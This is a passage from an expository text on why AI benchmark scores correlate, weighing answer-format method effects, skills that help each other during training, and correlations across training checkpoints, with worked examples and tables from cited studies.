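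Suppose that two multiple-choice benchmarks test unrelated abilities, a_1 and a_2, and that skill at multiple choice, m, accounts for 30% of the variance in each. If a_1, a_2 and m each have a variance of 1, the scores are

x_1 = √0.7 a_1 + √0.3 m and x_2 = √0.7 a_2 + √0.3 m

If m is also unrelated to both abilities, only the two m terms contribute to the correlation, which is √0.3 × √0.3 = 0.30. A researcher who saw only the scores might attribute this correlation to a weak general ability.

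### Several traits, each measured by several methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to tell the two apart. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Researchers measure several traits, using the same set of methods for each, then correlate all the results. They need several traits and several methods because, when two traits are measured by a single method, a high correlation could come from either the traits or the method.

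In the next example, mathematical and historical ability correlate at 0.6, and skill at the format again accounts for 30% of the variance in every test:

| Pair of tests | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and history, both multiple choice | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice and written | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice, and history, written | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

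The shared format contributes 0.30, the difference between the first and last rows. The first two rows also violate one of Campbell and Fiske's rules for a valid test, which is that it should correlate more strongly with another measure of the same trait than with a test of a different trait that uses the same method.

Real tests often broke this rule. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Even though the word-association test was unreliable, that correlation could have been as high as about 0.48.

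The comparison can miss a method effect if skills at different answer formats are correlated. If skill at multiple choice and skill at written answers correlated at 0.8, the value in the last row of the table would rise to 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66. The difference would shrink to 0.06, even though format would matter as much as before.

What counts as a method also depends on what the tester wants to measure. Following instructions is part of the method in a history benchmark, but it is the skill that an instruction-following benchmark is meant to measure. In the history benchmark it is also a subskill shared with many other tasks, so the format and subskill explanations partly overlap.

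### Capability benchmarks do not divide by subject

Desai and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 testing capabilities and 39 testing safety. They assigned each benchmark a concept, using the HELM collection's categories where these existed and otherwise what the benchmark's makers said it measured. The capability concepts were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. These labels are broad, with "reasoning" covering school mathematics, law school admission questions and deciding whether two database records describe the same thing.

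The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than mid-ranked ones, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on following an answer format. In the second group, bAbI's instructions were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on those. Dropping such benchmarks makes sense for studying ability, but the remaining 48 leave out some of the clearest format effects.

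Excluding summarization, pairs of capability benchmarks had the same average rank correlation, to two decimal places, whether or not they shared a concept. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark just as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning benchmark. Epoch AI had found a small difference between its own categories.

In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues used answers to individual questions from 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to predict answers from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They fitted it once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then tested both versions on answers they had held back, measuring accuracy on the scale that Zhou and colleagues used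 for their demand ratings, where guessing scores 0.5. Using separate abilities raised accuracy by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, and 0.011 for mixed pairs. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore improved predictions no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks did.

On safety benchmarks, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores for refusal and for avoiding needless refusal correlated at −0.42. Including separate abilities raised accuracy by 0.062 for such pairs. Testing the same models in the same way evidently doesn't guarantee a positive manifold.

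Desai and colleagues note as a limitation that they did not remove the general dimension before comparing benchmarks. Leaving it in could hide a subject effect. For example, if general ability alone produces a correlation of 0.70 and a shared subject adds 0.08, removing the general part leaves a partial correlation of 0.08/0.30, or 0.27, which is much easier to notice. But they found an average difference of about zero, so there may be little subject effect to uncover, unless benchmarks with the same concept happen to depend less on general ability.

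### Format against concept

To compare the influence of format and concept, Desai and colleagues took the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, because each of these concepts had benchmarks in more than one format. They then used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The result depended on how they classified the formats:

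| Classification of formats | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match, AI judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| AI judge, everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

Exact match compares a free-text answer with a key, while an AI judge grades it.

Format looks like the stronger influence in both rows, but not every concept was tested in every format. All the judge-scored benchmarks in this comparison measured refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge, so the second classification almost exactly separates refusal from ability. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks correlate with each other, while refusal benchmarks mostly follow a different pattern. The apparent effect of format in the regression could therefore just as well come from what the benchmarks measure.

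The exception is SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark. Its model rankings were more similar to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks. This is consistent with an effect of answer format, but it could also arise because recognizing the safer of two answers is a different task from refusing a request. SGBench-mcq correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks, but the question-level analysis favored separate abilities for both pairs by a wider margin than usual.

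The judge might also add a pattern, for instance by counting a certain style of apology as a refusal on every benchmark. Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a different judge, and the regression result did not change. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's quirks, but it could still come from tendencies that both judges share.

Bias benchmarks came closer to the crossed design, because several of them test bias by both gender and race. Correlations between scores from the same benchmark for different groups were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores from different benchmarks for the same group. The design of a bias benchmark clearly matters a great deal, but design includes how its makers define bias, so the effect is not due to answer format alone.

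### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a multiple-choice bias benchmark. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was larger by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This matters because developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

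The result is consistent with BBQ accuracy partly measuring reasoning, but the scoring method could also contribute. BBQ accuracy counts correct answers, as most reasoning benchmarks do, while many other bias scores measure how differently a model treats two groups.

### How formats separate models

Some models lose points because they don't answer in the required format. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 21% of benchmarks require a specific output format, and complex instructions can lower weaker models' scores disproportionately. Such instructions would widen the gap between weak and strong models on many benchmarks at once, which tends to raise the correlations.

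On questions with lettered options, chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) sometimes stated the right answer and then chose the wrong letter. The order of the options can also affect a model's choice, and *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that more accurate models are not necessarily less sensitive to it.

Answer options can also help a model. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, observed that models usually try to solve the problem first. If their answer is not among the options, which shows it is wrong, they try again or check each option in turn. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, using five ways of presenting the questions. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than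 they did in free text. When models could reason only before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-text performance.

Some options give the answer away without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
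| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro may contain more cues than MMLU because its makers used a language model to write extra wrong options.

These figures show that cues exist, but not that models normally use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues predicted the answers on several of 19 benchmarks from simple word patterns. Some language models did better on the questions that these patterns predicted, but the researchers call their evidence inconclusive. Reasoning also doesn't seem to make models much better at using the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reasoning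 raised accuracy in 27 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the whole question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options.

The wording of a prompt can change results too. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far an assertive framing swayed models' answers and found average effects of 20, 29 and 43 percentage points with three different wordings. Models also differed greatly in how easily the framing swayed them. Changing only the judge's instructions can also reorder models. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the rankings of four models on a question-answering task agreed at a Kendall's tau of only 0.18 across five versions of those instructions, though with so few models, small changes in score can produce large changes in rank. Judgments may be more consistent when the judge is given the correct answer, since Chandak and colleagues found that rankings hardly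 changed when they used different models to compare answers with a key.

Models' sensitivity to prompt wording raises the correlation between two benchmarks only if the same models handle both benchmarks' prompts better. Otherwise it adds noise, which weakens the correlation.

### The same questions in different formats

The most direct evidence comes from studies that change a question's format but keep its content. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three wordings of each. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, an open model, solved 77% of the questions in at least one format but only 12% in all four.

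This contrast exaggerates the inconsistency, because random guessing would solve half the true/false questions under that rule. A fairer comparison starts with the fill-in-the-blank questions, the hardest format. GLM4-9B solved 25% of them, and it solved about half of that 25% in every other format too. A larger version, GLM4-32B, solved 26% of all the questions in all four formats, so the ability to handle different formats seems to improve with scale.

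Training can also raise a model's accuracy in one answer format but not another. Extra practice on multiple choice raised GLM4-9B's accuracy in that format from 48% to 53%, while its fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell from 25% to 23%. Practice in all four formats improved accuracy in all four. Similarly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead in multiple choice did not carry over to the cloze format.

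*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) reports a similar separation in a model followed through training. In 48% of the cases tested, the model could already produce a fact in one format but not reliably in a second, even though it could handle the second format in general.

Such inconsistency on individual questions does not necessarily change how models compare overall. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems six medical cases in both multiple-choice and free-response form. The verdict differed between formats in 16 of 42 comparisons, with ten favoring free response and six favoring multiple choice. If these differences are spread evenly across models, they largely cancel out in the totals.

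Evidence is mixed on whether answer format changes how models rank overall. The study of news chatbots found that multiple choice raised accuracy by 16–17% but did not change the chatbots' ranking. Chandak and colleagues found larger shifts in ranking when they tested 17 models on questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro without the answer options. Several small commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose, while some open models fell.

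### How much of the correlation format could explain

*OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, allows a rough estimate of how much a shared answer format adds to the correlation between benchmarks. Its multiple-choice and open-response scores correlated at 0.94 across 11 models. If skill specific to each format accounted for a share v of the variance in each set of scores, and nothing else separated them, the correlation would be 1 − v. So v would be about 6%, or at most about 16% if the true correlation is at the bottom of the 95% interval. A shared multiple-choice format would then add about 0.06 to the correlation between two benchmarks, which is small compared with the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks.

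The estimate applies to a sample of models with a wide range of ability. Among the four proprietary models in *OmniVCBench*, scores on the two formats correlated at only 0.21. Four models are too few to establish much, but format would matter more among models that differ less in ability.

The comparison by Desai and colleagues also suggests that answer format has a small effect on the correlations among capability benchmarks. Multiple-choice and exact-match benchmarks did not form clearly separate groups, although the judge-scored refusal benchmarks formed a fairly distinct one. If skill at choosing among lettered options produced most of the correlations, multiple-choice benchmarks should have correlated much more strongly with one another than with exact-match ones.

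This test would not detect a skill that both formats need, just as the comparison in the earlier example did not detect overlapping methods. The researchers generally told models to reply with only the answer, and limited multiple-choice replies to five tokens and short free-text replies to ten. Models that cope badly with such limits would lose points in both formats. If format includes these shared demands, it could explain more than 0.06 of a correlation, and neither estimate sets a firm upper limit on its effect.

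### An experiment with every subject in every format

Researchers could measure these effects directly with a fully crossed experiment. They would take questions from several subjects, write each one in every format, and give all the versions to a large, varied set of models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes the same division for language models, in which an observed result is the sum of a trait, a method effect and random error. Liu and colleagues rewrote questions that would supply much of the material, but tested only a handful of models, too few to estimate correlations between subjects.

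The researchers would mainly compare how strongly mathematics and history scores correlate when the tests share a format and when they don't. A drop from 0.75 to 0.70 when the formats differed would mean that format-specific skill explains little of the correlation, while a drop to 0.20 would mean that it explains most of it. To test for skills that several formats share, the researchers could include formats with as little in common as possible, such as multiple-choice answers under a strict length limit and long written answers that people grade.

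The researchers should test each subject with different questions in each format. Otherwise a model that happens to have learned a particular fact would score higher in both, and the formats would seem to agree more than they do. They should also use several judges for the free-text answers, so that one judge's habits do not affect every subject.

Not every task would fit this design. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single clear answer that a model could reach without seeing the options. This removed more than half of their questions, and those left leaned towards science and mathematics. Long tasks such as repairing software have no natural multiple-choice version, so the experiment could not show how much format contributes to their correlations with other benchmarks.

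## Skills that help each other during training

According to mutualism, abilities correlate because skills help each other during training. In a neural network, learning to code would help a model learn mathematics faster or better, and learning mathematics would do the same for coding. Shared subskills and shared formats could make benchmarks correlate even if learning one skill had no effect on learning another.

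### What counts as mutual help

Suppose researchers copy one model many times. They give some copies extra practice in coding, some extra practice in mathematics, and the rest the same amount of unrelated practice. Four relations between the two skills would give different results:

| Relation | Effect of coding practice on mathematics | Effect of mathematics practice on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | Improves | Improves |
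| One-way transfer | Improves | None |
| Shared component | Improves until the model has learned the component | Improves until the model has learned the component |
| Both rise with total training | Same as unrelated practice | Same as unrelated practice |

Mutualism is hardest to tell apart from a shared component. For instance, coding and mathematics might both require keeping track of a variable's value, and practice in either could teach it. Researchers could check by teaching this component separately. If coding practice then stopped helping mathematics, the component was responsible. Under mutualism, coding practice would keep helping mathematics for as long as coding improved.

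Correlations can't show whether two skills help each other or only one helps the other. In the mutualism model, each skill's final level is its own limit plus whatever the other skills contribute. If coding contributes 0.6 of its level to mathematics, mathematics contributes nothing to coding, and the two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the skills correlate at 0.6/√(1 + 0.6²) = 0.51. If each skill instead contributes 0.3 of its level to the other, the correlation is almost the same, at 0.55.

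### How practice in one skill changes another

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. The gradient g of a task is the direction in which its error rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, give the standard approximation for what a step on task i does to the error L on task j:

L_j(θ − ηg_i) ≈ L_j(θ) − η g_i·g_j

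Here θ is the weights, η is the step size, and g_i·g_j is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching components. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is (3, 1) for mathematics and (2, −1) for coding. The product is 6 − 1 = 5, so with a step size of 0.01, a step on either task lowers the error on the other by about 0.05. If the gradient for history is (−1, 2), its product with the mathematics gradient is −3 + 2 = −1, so a step on either of those tasks raises the error on the other by about 0.01.

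The dot product of two tasks' gradients is the same in either order, so over a single small training step the help or harm is mutual. Unequal transfer must come from something else, such as larger gradients on one task, changes that build up over many steps, or tests on which the same fall in error produces different gains in accuracy.

Yang, Liu and colleagues measured how closely the gradients from six kinds of reasoning task aligned during the training of a small model. On a scale from −1 to 1, nearly all pairs stayed within 0.15 of zero. Questions about tables aligned positively with simulating programs, science and logic. Mathematics and coding aligned negatively with almost every other domain, and together they had the lowest value of any pair. The researchers suggest that the base model had already been trained on so much mathematics and code that further training on them only sharpened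 specialised skills. Noise in the estimates pulls such values towards zero, so the true values may be somewhat further from it.

Gradients can align because tasks use the same internal features. If one part of a network tracks nested brackets, improving it could help with both algebra and code. The 2026 paper *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* compared base models with specialised versions to find the internal channels whose activity differed most. Mathematics, science and code in the same language shared some but not all of these channels, and the overlap between languages was generally low. Tasks that share a channel can affect each other, but the effect can be harmful if they need the channel to do different things.

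One skill can also be a prerequisite for another. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), models had to follow a chain of relationships between people and name the person at the end. Some training documents stated single facts, and others worked through whole chains. On chains that included facts missing from the worked examples, models trained on both kinds of document did better than models trained on either kind alone. The single-fact documents gave the models facts they needed for the reasoning. Mutualism would also require practice in reasoning to improve memory for the facts, which the experiment did not test.

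Three processes work against mutual help:

- **Competition for capacity:** a small network may have to give up some accuracy on one task to represent another.
- **Conflicting gradients:** steps that improve one task make the other worse, as with mathematics and history in the two-weight network.
- **Forgetting:** when practice in a skill stops, later training can overwrite the weights it depended on.

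### Code and logic before or alongside language

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models with about 374 million parameters on different mixtures of English text and code. In one design, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less English. In the other, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of English plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They trained five models for each mixture.

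More code in the training data improved arithmetic and tasks with structured output, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. It could also harm tasks that depend on syntax, word forms or knowledge of the world, and it increased the variation in results across tasks. Models that differed only in their share of code would therefore show negative correlations between some benchmarks.

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) tested the effect of teaching a model logic before language. A model with 254 million parameters first learned to predict the next step in formal derivations, using about 2.5 billion tokens built from 247 rules of inference. The researchers then discarded the parts tied to the logical symbols, kept the rest of the network, and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with a model that started from random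 weights and with two that were first trained on other symbolic tasks.

| First stage | Final accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|
| Formal derivations | 87.4% |
| Matching brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and combining sets | 76.8% |

After training on 2.5 billion tokens of logic, the logic model needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text to reach 80% than the model with no first stage. Sorting practice did not help, so the benefit depended on what the model had practised. The logic model was only slightly better at general text prediction, with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, about 1% lower. The choice of tasks may exaggerate the gain, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those on which at least one model with a first stage had reached 80%.

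This is good evidence that early practice in one skill can speed up the learning of others. But the study did not test whether learning language first helps a model learn logic faster, so it shows transfer in only one direction.

### Mathematics training and its effects elsewhere

How a model is trained on mathematics strongly affects what it gains in other areas. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce solutions that a larger model had written with its "thinking" mode either on or off. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was correct.

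| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, thinking on | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, thinking off | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Each figure is the average of four benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because some printed averages don't match them. Supervised training lowered the model's score by about a third to a half on non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. It also lowered the coding score from 29.7 to between 21.9 and 23.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 existing models.

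They attribute the difference to how far each method shifts a model's internal representations. This explanation fits the mathematics tasks, where reinforcement learning caused less than half as much shift as either supervised version. It fits the non-reasoning tasks less well, because the shift was similar after reinforcement learning (36.9) and supervised training with thinking on (38.2), but the models averaged 53.2 and 21.1, respectively.

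Part of the transfer may come from learning to give usable answers rather than from mathematical skill. On ACPBench, a test of planning, the base model scored 10.7 and all three trained versions scored between 65 and 70. Such a large and uniform jump suggests that the base model often failed to give a usable answer, and that each version's training fixed this.

Other studies agree that supervised training is riskier, but they do not agree that reinforcement learning brings wide gains. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that after training only on mathematics, models got somewhat worse at non-reasoning tasks with either method, though less so with reinforcement learning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared the methods on logical proofs, using equal numbers of training sequences, and supervised training again led to specialisation and forgetting. Reinforcement learning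 with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone, left accuracy on the proofs near the base model's 34%, so to improve on this task the model needed to learn which answers were correct.

Mathematics itself is much easier to improve. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Since chat is unlikely to teach algebra, it's more likely that the base model could already do the mathematics and that either kind of training brought the ability out. Similarly, *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games raised algebra by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. Mutualism can't explain that gain, because the model's skill at the games had hardly grown and so could not have been what helped its algebra.

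### Effects measured in both directions

The mutualism model requires a full table of how each skill affects every other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close in *When Domains Interact*, which covers four domains. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one domain, then tested it on all four. In the logic problems, the model must work out who is lying and who is telling the truth. The puzzles come in 36 types. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

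| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Every entry is positive, as mutualism predicts. But mathematics improved by similar amounts whatever the model practised, which again suggests that training brought out an ability the model already had. On a science test with four options per question, the model scored about 10% before training, while guessing would give 25%. Mathematics practice raised the score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so the gain probably came from giving usable answers more often.

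The researchers also trained models on two domains in sequence. This is a better test of mutualism because it shows whether learning one skill first raises the level a model reaches after practising the second directly. The next table compares these models' final scores with those of models that practised only the second domain.

| Trained first on | Then mathematics | Then science | Then logic | Then puzzles |
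|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | | +2.5 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Science | −5.0 | | −7.6 | +1.7 |
| Logic | +0.1 | −0.2 | | +0.1 |
| Puzzles | −3.1 | +0.7 | −1.1 | |

The average effect was −1.2 points. Only science and puzzles helped each other, and the gains were small enough to be noise. Forgetting was sometimes severe. When a model trained on science was then trained on mathematics, its science score fell by 12.9 points.

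Sequential training may be an unfair test of mutualism, since the first skill can fade before it has helped the second. Training on mathematics, science and logic together avoids this problem. The model trained this way scored 7.2 points higher in logic and 1.7 higher in science than models trained on a single domain, but 2.3 lower in mathematics. Yang, Liu and colleagues found a result more favourable to mutualism. Their model trained on six domains beat every single-domain model, even in that model's own domain. However, its training set contained six times as many problems, so general practice in reasoning and answering could explain the advantage.

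The largest table of effects is in *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025). It covers four multiple-choice benchmarks in 11 languages, which makes 44 combinations, each of which served as both a source of training and a target for testing. The researchers fine-tuned nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, using at most 300 examples at a time. Averaged over models and languages, these were the effects between benchmarks in the same language, in percentage points:

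| Pair of benchmarks | Effect of training on the first on the second | Effect of training on the second on the first |
|---|---|---|
| ARC and HellaSwag | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ARC and Global-MMLU | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag and Global-MMLU | 2.55 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA and HellaSwag | 1.24 | −0.15 |
| TruthfulQA and Global-MMLU | 2.71 | −0.14 |
| TruthfulQA and ARC | −0.43 | −0.01 |

Three of the six pairs show gains in both directions, but the smaller gain is at most 0.24 points. About 11% of the individual effects between tasks in the same language are losses of at least one point.

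Scores on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose when models trained on any of the other benchmarks, but training on Global-MMLU barely improved scores on the others. Oddly, training on Global-MMLU itself in a different language raised Global-MMLU scores by only 0.69 points on average. If the other benchmarks had taught relevant knowledge, Global-MMLU's own questions should have taught at least as much. In these comparisons between tasks, the task a model was tested on accounted for 49% of the variation in the effects, and the task it trained on accounted for only 2%.

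Studies also differ on which skills help others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested transfer in all twelve directions between four domains and found improvement in nine. Training on mathematics helped every other domain, while training on database queries harmed mathematics. These figures are guaranteed minimum accuracies, not ordinary test scores. In the experiments by Yang, Liu and colleagues, mathematics was among the least helpful domains. Training on it raised simulation scores by 5.0 points, compared with 14.6 for training on tables. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on puzzles helped mathematics but not coding. Which skills help each other evidently depends on the base model and the problems, so there may be no single pattern that holds for language models in general.

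### Independent skills that look connected

Skills can improve together even if they never affect one another. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) analysed the multitask sparse parity problem in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. In this toy task, which Michaud and colleagues had also used, each skill is working out whether certain digits have an odd or even sum. Each example has a label showing which skill it requires. In the mathematical model, each skill has its own function, which is zero on every other skill's examples, so learning one skill cannot change another.

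The strength R_k of skill k after training time T is

R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)e^(−2ηP_kST))

where S is full strength, R_k(0) is the starting strength, η is the learning rate and P_k is how often the skill appears in the data. This is an S-shaped curve, and it solves the mutualism growth equation with every coupling set to zero. Rarer skills follow the same curve more slowly. As in the quantization hypothesis, P_k is proportional to k^−(α+1). If α is 0.6 and all skills start equally weak, the second skill takes 3 times as long as the first and the fifth takes 13 times as long.

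The total error is an average over the skills, weighted by how often each appears. The error on each skill drops fairly suddenly when the model learns it. Later skills account for smaller shares of the total and are learned further apart, so with many skills the total falls smoothly, roughly in proportion to T^(−α/(α+1)). When α is 0.6, ten times as much training reduces the error to about 42% of what it was.

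Nam and colleagues adjusted one constant in their model to fit a small neural network that was learning a single skill. The model then predicted when a network would learn each of five skills. The network had to discover the relevant digits for itself, so its skills could have interacted, but the predictions worked without assuming any interaction.

Like models that have learned different numbers of quanta, models that stopped training at different times would show a positive manifold. A researcher who saw only their scores might conclude that early skills had helped later ones. Smooth improvement, a regular order of learning and positive correlations are therefore not evidence that skills help each other.

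The parity model's designers chose tasks with nothing in common, so the model doesn't show that real language skills are independent. Researchers could test whether skills interact by leaving one out of the training data while keeping the number of examples of every other skill the same. The other skills would develop at the same pace if they are independent, as in the parity model, but more slowly or to a lower level if mutualism is correct.

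### Whether the effects are large enough

The mutualism equations can be used to calculate how much transfer between skills would produce a given correlation. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tests, and Ilić and Gignac found 0.73. For each of these correlations, the table shows how much every other skill must gain when training raises one skill by 10 points. These figures apply if all couplings are equal, the skills' limits are uncorrelated and vary equally, and growth has finished.

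| Number of skills | For a correlation of 0.56 | For a correlation of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 16 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

The requirement falls as the number of skills grows, because each skill gets help from more directions.

Some measured effects appear to be large enough. In the four-domain experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues, training on one domain raised scores in the others by an average of 3.0 points for every 10 points gained in the trained domain. In *Donors and Recipients*, training on a benchmark raised its own score by about 2 points and the other benchmarks' scores by 0.81, or about 4 points for every 10.

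The first figure includes gains that disappeared on average once the model had trained directly on the target domain. The second comes mostly from Global-MMLU, and the other three benchmarks gained only 0.15 points on average, or less than 1 for every 10. These experiments therefore provide little evidence that mutualism is the main source of the correlations.

These studies don't rule it out, because they all began with models that had already finished pretraining. If skills help each other mainly while they are first forming, as early practice in logic seems to help language, fine-tuning experiments would miss most of the effect. None of these studies measured the full set of effects that skills have on each other during pretraining, or used measured effects between skills to predict how benchmark scores correlate across models.

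### What would have to differ between models

Mutual help can make scores correlate only if models differ in their limits or their couplings. The usual version of the theory lets the limits vary. A language model's limit on a skill might depend on how much good training material its developer had in that subject. A model trained on more good code would then also get better at mathematics, and vice versa. But if developers with more money had better material in every subject, the limits would correlate, and so would the scores, even without mutual help.

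The couplings could also vary between models. Van der Maas and colleagues treat them as equal for all people but say that they probably aren't. Suppose that two models have the same four skills, each with a limit of 10. If the first model's couplings are 0.05, each of its skills ends at 10/(1 − 3 × 0.05) = 11.8. If the second model's are 0.10, each ends at 14.3. The second model is better at every skill even though its limits are the same. If skills help each other more in larger networks, scale would be the common cause, and it would act through mutual help.

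The most relevant experiment compares models that differ in their data but not in their compute. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. They used two model sizes, 240 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens and 1 billion parameters trained on 52 billion tokens. Within each size, the parameter count and amount of training were constant, so neither could cause a correlation.

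Among the smaller models, a data mixture that improved one benchmark often worsened another in the same category. Among the larger models, benchmarks within a category became positively correlated. This would be expected if small networks lack the capacity for several skills and larger ones let related skills support each other. But some of the web text may simply have been better for every task, and with only nine mixtures, two unrelated benchmarks can correlate by chance at up to about 0.67 in either direction. The finding also concerns benchmarks of the same kind, such as several tests of common sense. To explain the positive manifold, skills would have to help each other across subjects too, because benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly as those from the same one.

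## Abilities developing together across checkpoints of one training run

Unlike the fine-tuning experiments, checkpoints saved during pretraining show skills as they form. All the checkpoints of a run share one developer, design and planned supply of data, so differences in budget, model size or release decisions, which could explain correlations between separate models, can't make their scores rise together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compare checkpoints of the same run for this reason in *Crosscoding Through Time*.

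Even within a run, the training data can change by design. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OLMo-2-7B, an open model, trained first on a broad mixture of mostly web text and then on selected, more task-focused material. After 5 billion tokens of the selected material, its accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems had risen from 2.5% to 13.5%. A researcher who assumed that the mixture stayed the same throughout the run would wrongly attribute this gain to more training instead of the new data.

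### Two unrelated skills that correlate at 0.97

The main thing that differs between checkpoints is the amount of training, and this sets a trap. Most scores rise during training, and any two rising curves correlate. In this invented run, coding and history have no effect on each other:

| Checkpoint | Coding | Gain in coding | History | Gain in history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 20 | |
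| 2 | 12 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 34 | 10 |
| 5 | 34 | 10 | 44 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 6 | 50 | 6 |

The coding and history scores correlate at 0.97, and their rank correlation is exactly 1 because both rise at every checkpoint. Their gains between checkpoints correlate at 0. Large gains in history were no more likely than usual when coding scores rose a lot.

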